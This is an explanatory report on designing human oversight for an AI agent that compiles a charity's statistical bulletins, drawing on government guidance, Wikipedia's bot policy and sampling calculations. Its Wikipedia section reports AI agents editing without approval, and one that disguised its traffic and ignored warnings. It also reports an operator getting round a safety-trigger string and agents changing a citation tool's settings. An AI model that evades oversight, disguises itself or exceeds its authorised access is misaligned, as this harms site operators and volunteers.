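Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice on AI agents in May 2026. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. It also recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by their likely impact, the chance that something goes wrong and whether anyone can reverse them. Under the advice, a person should approve any high-impact action or output before it takes effect.

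The agencies recommend that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. The charity's fixed approval point before publication would meet this recommendation. Relying only on an agent to call for help when it detects a problem, as the chart-drawing agent described earlier does, would not be enough.

The advice is about security, so most of its examples concern damage to computer systems. In one, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. When someone asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it deletes the records that would show an intrusion. But the agencies include outputs as well as actions, and they single out whatever is hard to reverse. That description fits a wrong total in a bulletin once a newspaper has printed it, even though the error damages no computer system.

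Some recommendations need adapting to data work. The agencies list "network egress" (traffic leaving the organisation's network) among the actions that may need approval. Taken literally, this would include every request the charity's agent sends to a council's website. The charity's list of approved addresses is a more practical way to follow the advice.

The agencies also recommend confirming critical outputs against several sources. A council's monthly count may have only one source, and comparing two copies of the same file wouldn't confirm the figure. The charity therefore has to read the file twice, independently, or ask the council.

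The agencies recommend detailed logs of what an agent did, which tools it used and what information it retrieved. The agent should not be able to alter these logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The logs would show whether the charity's agent opened all 40 files, but the charity would also need to log the analyst's work to check whether the analyst opened them.

Australian government bodies have recommended different arrangements. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for the federal government, gives a human on the loop as an example of suitable oversight for agents, supported by auditable logs of the agent's reasoning. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do. A department can combine the two by having a person watch the routine steps and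 approve the few with serious consequences. A department that reads only one document could easily choose a single arrangement for everything.

### Rules for official statistics

Britain has no separate rulebook for AI in official statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation expects producers to apply its Code of Practice for Statistics to AI as they would to any other method (*State of the Statistical System 2026*, 2026). Standard 6 of the revised Code, published in October 2025, requires producers to use suitable data and sound methods and to "assure the quality of the statistics across the production and release processes" (quoted by the UK's science and technology department, DSIT, 2026).

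This approach focuses on the quality of the statistic. It does not require human approval at a set point, so a statistical office could meet it with automatic tests, human checks or both. However, the office could not defend a wrong total by saying that someone had approved it.

The regulator is also updating its guidance on statistical models so that it clearly applies to AI. It says the new version will cover human oversight, quality assurance and accountability for outputs. It has asked the National Statistician's Office to explain how existing standards apply to AI, because there is still no overall picture of how much producers use AI.

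In *Ed Humpherson to Heads of Profession*, a letter to the senior statisticians in government departments, Humpherson (2026) expects new and updated statistics to follow the revised Code from the start. Producers of existing statistics need a plan with dates for complying. Introducing an agent into an existing series may well count as an update if it changes how the data are collected, so an office should not assume that it can wait to comply. The charity does not produce official statistics, but it could adopt the same standard voluntarily.

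The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has published a framework for responsible AI in official statistics. Its principles include fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, according to the Living Library, a digest of governance research. For the bulletin, accountability means that someone answers for the total, and validity depends on whether the total measures what it is supposed to measure. A named analyst can provide accountability but not validity, for instance by signing a bulletin in which one council has started counting hostels without saying so.

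### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also notes that people may trust an automated system too much, and recommends training reviewers and regularly auditing whether their oversight works.

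In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its impact, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, so a system that produces a monthly statistical table would rarely qualify.

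Federal guidelines from 2002 are more relevant to publishing. They require agencies to have a process for reviewing the quality of information before they release it, and to let people affected by an error ask for a correction. The guidelines apply whether a person, a script or an agent produced the figures, so the federal officials who want to take people out of high-volume tasks would still need a review process for anything their agencies publish.

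| Rule or guidance | What triggers human involvement | What people must do | Record | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI-written text on a matter of public interest, if the publisher omits the label | Examine the substance, check the facts and take editorial responsibility | Signatories of the Code describe their review process, but need not record each review | The Act is; the guidelines and the Code are not |
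| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | Understand, monitor, override or stop it | Logs that the system generates | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Six security agencies | An action or output that has a high impact or is hard to reverse | Approve it beforehand | Logs of the agent's actions, tools and sources | No |
| UK Code of Practice for Statistics | Production of official statistics by any method | Assure quality up to and including release | Published policies and statements of compliance | For official statistics |
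| Singapore's framework | An important step, such as an irreversible action | Approve it, and audit whether oversight works | Results of the audits | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI that is a main basis for decisions affecting rights or safety | Oversee the system after suitable training | Impact assessment | For federal agencies |

### An effective check or only a person's presence

If the charity's analyst approved every bulletin within ten seconds, without opening a file, there would be a person in the loop but the check would be worthless.

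Under the EU guidelines this approval would fail because the analyst has not engaged with the substance, so the charity would have to label the bulletin. But an inspector might never discover the problem if the charity kept only the documents that the Code requires. The UK Code also requires more than a signature, and ten seconds is not enough to assure the quality of 200 figures. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but an audit of the kind it recommends should reveal the habit of hasty approval.

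The security agencies' advice is less demanding on this point. They recommend prior approval, clear responsibility and regular tests of whether an agent can get round its human overseers, but not tests of whether those overseers notice a wrong figure. The ten-second approval of the bulletin would therefore satisfy the recommendation for prior approval but defeat its purpose. The Digital Transformation Agency's example of a person who observes and intervenes has the same weakness if nobody checks whether that person notices anything.

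None of these texts sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. That is understandable, because a reasonable minimum depends on the harm an error could do, and few organisations have measured how many errors their reviewers catch. But reviewers who try hard still miss many errors, so an organisation can meet even the EU's requirement to check facts and still publish errors.

The charity can fill this gap with little effort by keeping more records than the Code specifies. For each bulletin, its software can record who reviewed it, which saved files they opened, which figures they rejected and the fingerprint of the version they signed. A separate file can hold the results of the seeded errors. If an inspector, a trustee or a council later asks whether anyone really checked the October figures, the charity can show what the analyst did.

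## Loosening and tightening oversight with experience

The charity can use the same records to judge whether it checks too much or too little. If the analyst has compared hundreds of counts with their sources and found no error, some of those comparisons are probably unnecessary. But if the analyst has missed half the seeded errors, the charity needs a better way of checking before it drops any checks.

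### The charity's first rule

When the charity starts using the agent, it doesn't know how often the agent misreads a count. It should begin with more checking than it expects to need, because the early checks also measure the error rate, which the charity would otherwise have to learn from readers' complaints.

| Step | Oversight | What brings in a person | Who | What the charity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
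| 1–2: find and download files | Agent runs alone | A new address, a refusal, a log-in or a locked file | Deputy | Address, time, saved copy, decision |
| 3: read the counts | Human in the loop | Every count | Analyst | The analyst's reading beside the agent's |
| 4–5: handle gaps and doubtful counts | Human in the loop for exceptions | A failed test, or a case the analysis plan doesn't cover | Deputy | The count, the test, the decision and the reason |
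| 6–7: merge, add up, compare | Script runs alone | A total that doesn't match, or a small count | Deputy | Test results and version of the script |
| 8: write text, draw chart | Agent runs alone | A sentence outside the template | Analyst | Draft and version of the model |
| 9: post the bulletin | Human in the loop | Every bulletin | Analyst, or deputy if away | Name, date, files opened, fingerprint |
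| 10: correct or withdraw | Human in the loop | A reported error | Anyone may withdraw, only the analyst or deputy may restore | Both versions and the cause |

The charity can change each row separately, since a good record at reading counts is no evidence that the agent writes accurate sentences. If the deputy has looked at 50 flagged counts and all were correct, the test may be too sensitive, and the charity can raise the threshold for flagging.

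Removing a check saves the analyst time, so someone else, such as the charity's director, should approve any loosening of the rule. Anyone on the staff should be able to tighten it immediately.

### How Wikipedia approves automated editing

English-language Wikipedia lets programs called bots edit without a person approving each change, but people first approve the task. Under the site's bot policy, the operator creates a separate account for the bot and files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do. Other editors can comment on the request. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with technical experience, then usually allows a short trial. During the trial, the bot has to edit slowly enough for people to review its changes, and the operator repairs any damage.

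If the trial goes well, the group approves that one task. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs a new approval before it can remove deleted files. Many bots have a stop button on their page, and administrators can block a bot that goes beyond its approval. Editors can also ask the group to reconsider an approval.

The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections, because an operator can rarely foresee every case where the change would be wrong. One exception is removing vandalism, if editors have agreed on how often a bot may undo a good edit by mistake.

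The charity can use the same sequence. Its director could approve filling in the monthly tables after a trial, and run a separate trial before approving corrections to old bulletins.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In early March 2026 a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia and created several articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers reviewing new pages recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, and an editor blocked it. Gizmodo reports that a post on the agent's blog later called the block fair because the agent had not applied for approval.

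The older rules therefore allowed the agent to be removed once people had found it, but did little to help them find it. The rules were written for bots that stand out by their speed or volume, but TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace. They also rely on operators to come forward. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and made its traffic look as if it came from ordinary households. Editors blocked that account too.

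One attempt to stop TomWikiAssist worked only briefly. An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude models, and the agent stopped posting. About a week later another editor tried the string again without effect. Public records of the agent's code suggested that its operator had changed the program since then. The account block kept working because it did not depend on how the agent responded, although editors had to extend it to the account's discussion page, where the agent was posting complaints about them. The charity's stop button should also work from outside the agent, for example by withdrawing its login.

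Wikipedia then tightened its rules on text. An earlier guideline had banned only articles that a model wrote from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one bans using models "to generate or rewrite" articles but still allows them for copy-editing and translation, as Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) reports. In August editors extended fast-track deletion to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages", according to *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026). Since these rules concern the text, editors can apply them without proving whether a person or an agent posted it.

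It is too early to know how well the rules work. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports that detection software flagged about 20 per cent of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 or 16 per cent in early 2026. Lebleu, the volunteer who proposed the March guideline, said the rules might explain the fall, but models might also have become harder to detect.

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to its report, *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), almost all the agents' edits were tests on practice pages. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other websites. Nobody had sought approval for any of the edits. English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of tests on practice pages without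 approval, so some of the tests might have been acceptable there, but that exception would not cover the changes to the tool.

The agents also made millions of automated requests, which the foundation thinks may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI is reviewing the activity with the foundation but has not verified that the requests contributed to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

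Wikipedia can approve a task only if an operator asks, and it may not know who runs an agent that starts editing without asking. The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. The charity, by contrast, knows which agent it runs and controls that agent's login, so the older bot model suits the charity better than it now suits Wikipedia.

### How many clean results justify less checking

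At the costs assumed earlier, checking one more count is worthwhile only if more than 1.25 per cent of counts are wrong. The charity could therefore stop checking every count once it is confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

Suppose the agent gets exactly 1 per cent of counts wrong and its errors are independent. The chance that *n* checked counts are all correct is 0.99^*n*, which falls just below 5 per cent when *n* is 299. If the analyst checks 299 counts and all are correct, the charity can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. At 200 counts a month, checking 299 takes less than two months.

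Evidence about whole bulletins accumulates much more slowly. The table shows how many checks each claim needs at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim | No errors found | One error found | No errors found, but the reviewer catches only 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of counts are wrong | 299 counts | 473 counts | 498 counts |
| Fewer than 5% of bulletins contain a material error | 59 bulletins | 93 bulletins | 99 bulletins |

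The charity would need nearly five years to publish 59 monthly bulletins, and it will probably have changed models several times by then. A clean record alone is therefore unlikely to justify dropping the sign-off. An organisation that publishes daily could publish 59 releases in two months, but it would also publish errors more often if its agent were unreliable.

The charity has to fix the number of checks in advance. If it starts again after every error and waits for 299 correct counts in a row, it will eventually get them even from an agent with an error rate well above 1 per cent.

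### Errors that occur together

The figure of 299 is based on treating every count as a separate test of the agent, but a council's five counts come from one file and can all be wrong at once. In the extreme case, if a council's counts were always all right or all wrong, 299 counts would amount to about 60 tests, and 60 clean tests show only that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, the analyst would then have to check 299 files, which takes seven and a half months.

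Files from the same council are also alike. An agent that reads Northford's spreadsheet correctly in September will probably do so again in October, so the second month adds less evidence than the first. Even a long record without errors mostly shows that the agent can read those 40 layouts, and it could still misread a new one.

The agent and the reviewer can also fail on the same files. Ghanem describes an experiment in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In the earlier example of confusing PDFs, the reviewer caught only 20 per cent of the agent's own errors. If that reviewer found no errors in 299 counts, the result would show only that the true error rate is below about 5 per cent.

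The charity should therefore count files instead of figures and keep separate results for spreadsheets, web pages and PDFs. It can then check fewer spreadsheets if their record is good, while the analyst still reads every PDF.

### Testing the agent on past months

The charity can get more evidence without waiting, because the tables an analyst used to fill in by hand still exist. If the charity also kept the councils' files, the agent could work through five years of them in a few days, and its figures could be compared with the analyst's. Where the two differ, someone has to check the file, since the analyst may have made the mistake.

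Such a test can mislead in several ways. Councils replace old files, so a file downloaded today may contain revised figures that the analyst did not have at the time. The agent could also find the answers in old bulletins on the charity's website, so it should work offline with only the saved files. Even then, the model may have seen some of the bulletins in training.

The charity will also want to use the agent's mistakes on past months to improve its instructions. It should set some months aside for a final test, because the agent will look better than it is when tested on the months used to improve it.

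Even a fair test on past months covers only past conditions. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a software update reduces the memory available to it. An agent could likewise fail when a council redesigns its spreadsheet. A test on saved files also leaves out live websites, and it cannot measure whether the analyst will stay attentive.

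The two kinds of evidence work best together. The charity could first require 299 past files without an error, about eight months' worth, and then two live months in which the analyst checks all 200 counts. If one of the past files contains an error, the charity can extend that test to 473 files.

### Which counts to keep checking

Once the agent has passed, the charity might replace the full check with a random sample. But if one of the 200 counts is wrong, a colleague who checks 20 at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, even if the error is in the PDF behind the false headline of 9,310. The analyst should therefore still read all 40 headline counts every month.

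A sample is more useful for the other 160 counts, where a single error usually does less damage. Checking 20 of them a month takes more work than the prevented errors alone would justify, but it lets the charity see whether the error rate is rising.

How the colleague chooses the 20 counts also matters. Suppose the agent has mixed up the columns for one council's four other counts, so that all four are wrong. The colleague has a 12.5 per cent chance of catching this by checking all four counts from five councils, and a 50 per cent chance by checking one count from each of 20 councils. If only one count is wrong, the chance is 12.5 per cent with either method.

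Checking 40 headline counts, 20 sampled counts and about ten flagged ones takes two hours and 20 minutes a month instead of six hours and 40 minutes.

### When to tighten the rule again

Evidence about the agent becomes less reliable when the agent or its surroundings change. Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing down the important assumptions behind a test, monitoring them and tracking versions. For the charity, these assumptions include which model the agent uses and what each council's file looks like.

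| Event | What the charity does | When it can loosen again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Repeats the test on past files, then checks all 200 counts | After two live months without an error |
| A council changes its file or definitions | Checks all of that council's counts | After three correct months |
| The bulletin gains a new audience | Checks the counts that the new readers rely on | If they stop relying on them |
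| A material error reaches readers | Returns the step that failed to the first rule | Once a test catches the same error |
| The analyst's catch rate falls | Has a second person read the headline counts | Once the catch rate recovers |

A new model may be more accurate on average and still misread files that the old one read correctly. Some providers update a model without changing its name, so the charity should choose a fixed version where it can. It doesn't need to repeat the whole test when someone corrects a typo in the template. Similarly, under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators can make small fixes without a new approval, but they are expected to watch bots with administrator powers closely after code updates.

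A new audience can change the rule even if the agent works as before. Suppose a council starts using the bulletin's count of children in temporary accommodation to set a budget. An error in that count could now cost families money, so the analyst should check all 40 of those counts every month as well, which takes another 80 minutes.

After an incident, the charity should first find the step that failed. If the agent misread a PDF, adding an approval step for downloads would not have helped and would add to the analyst's approval fatigue. Errors the analyst catches at sign-off are also useful evidence, because they reveal a weakness before it affects readers.

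A falling catch rate is hard to detect with few seeded errors. If the analyst's true rate is still 60 per cent, they will catch seven or fewer of 20 seeded errors only about 2 per cent of the time, so a result that low is a good reason to act. But if the true rate has fallen to 50 per cent, they will catch seven or fewer only 13 per cent of the time. A charity that acts only on results of seven or fewer would usually miss a moderate decline, so it should combine results over a longer period to detect one.

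### What companies do

Companies seem to have become more cautious in the summer of 2026, according to surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat (Plumb 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In July, 75 per cent of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said that their organisation let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or was preparing to allow this within a year. In August, the figure was 56 per cent. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

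The 56 per cent includes 24 per cent that were still working towards allowing such changes. The other 32 per cent already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that use agents. A random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but these respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Different groups answered in July and August, so the surveys do not show that any particular company changed its mind. In August, 53 per cent of respondents had the final say over buying AI, compared with 44 per cent in July. But the share fell among these decision-makers too, from 88 to 61 per cent, so the change in the mix does not fully explain the drop.

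Spending priorities barely changed. When asked which investment in reliability would grow most, 30 per cent of respondents chose human review in August and 31 per cent in July. Plumb also notes that the data do not establish why companies became more cautious.

The surveys covered code and system changes, so they give little indication of how often agents publish statistics unchecked. A more relevant result is that 61 per cent of respondents at organisations that test their AI before release reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or AI feature passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. This is a reason to keep checking live work after a successful test, but it does not give a failure rate, because an organisation with one failure in a thousand releases counts the same as one with a failure every week.
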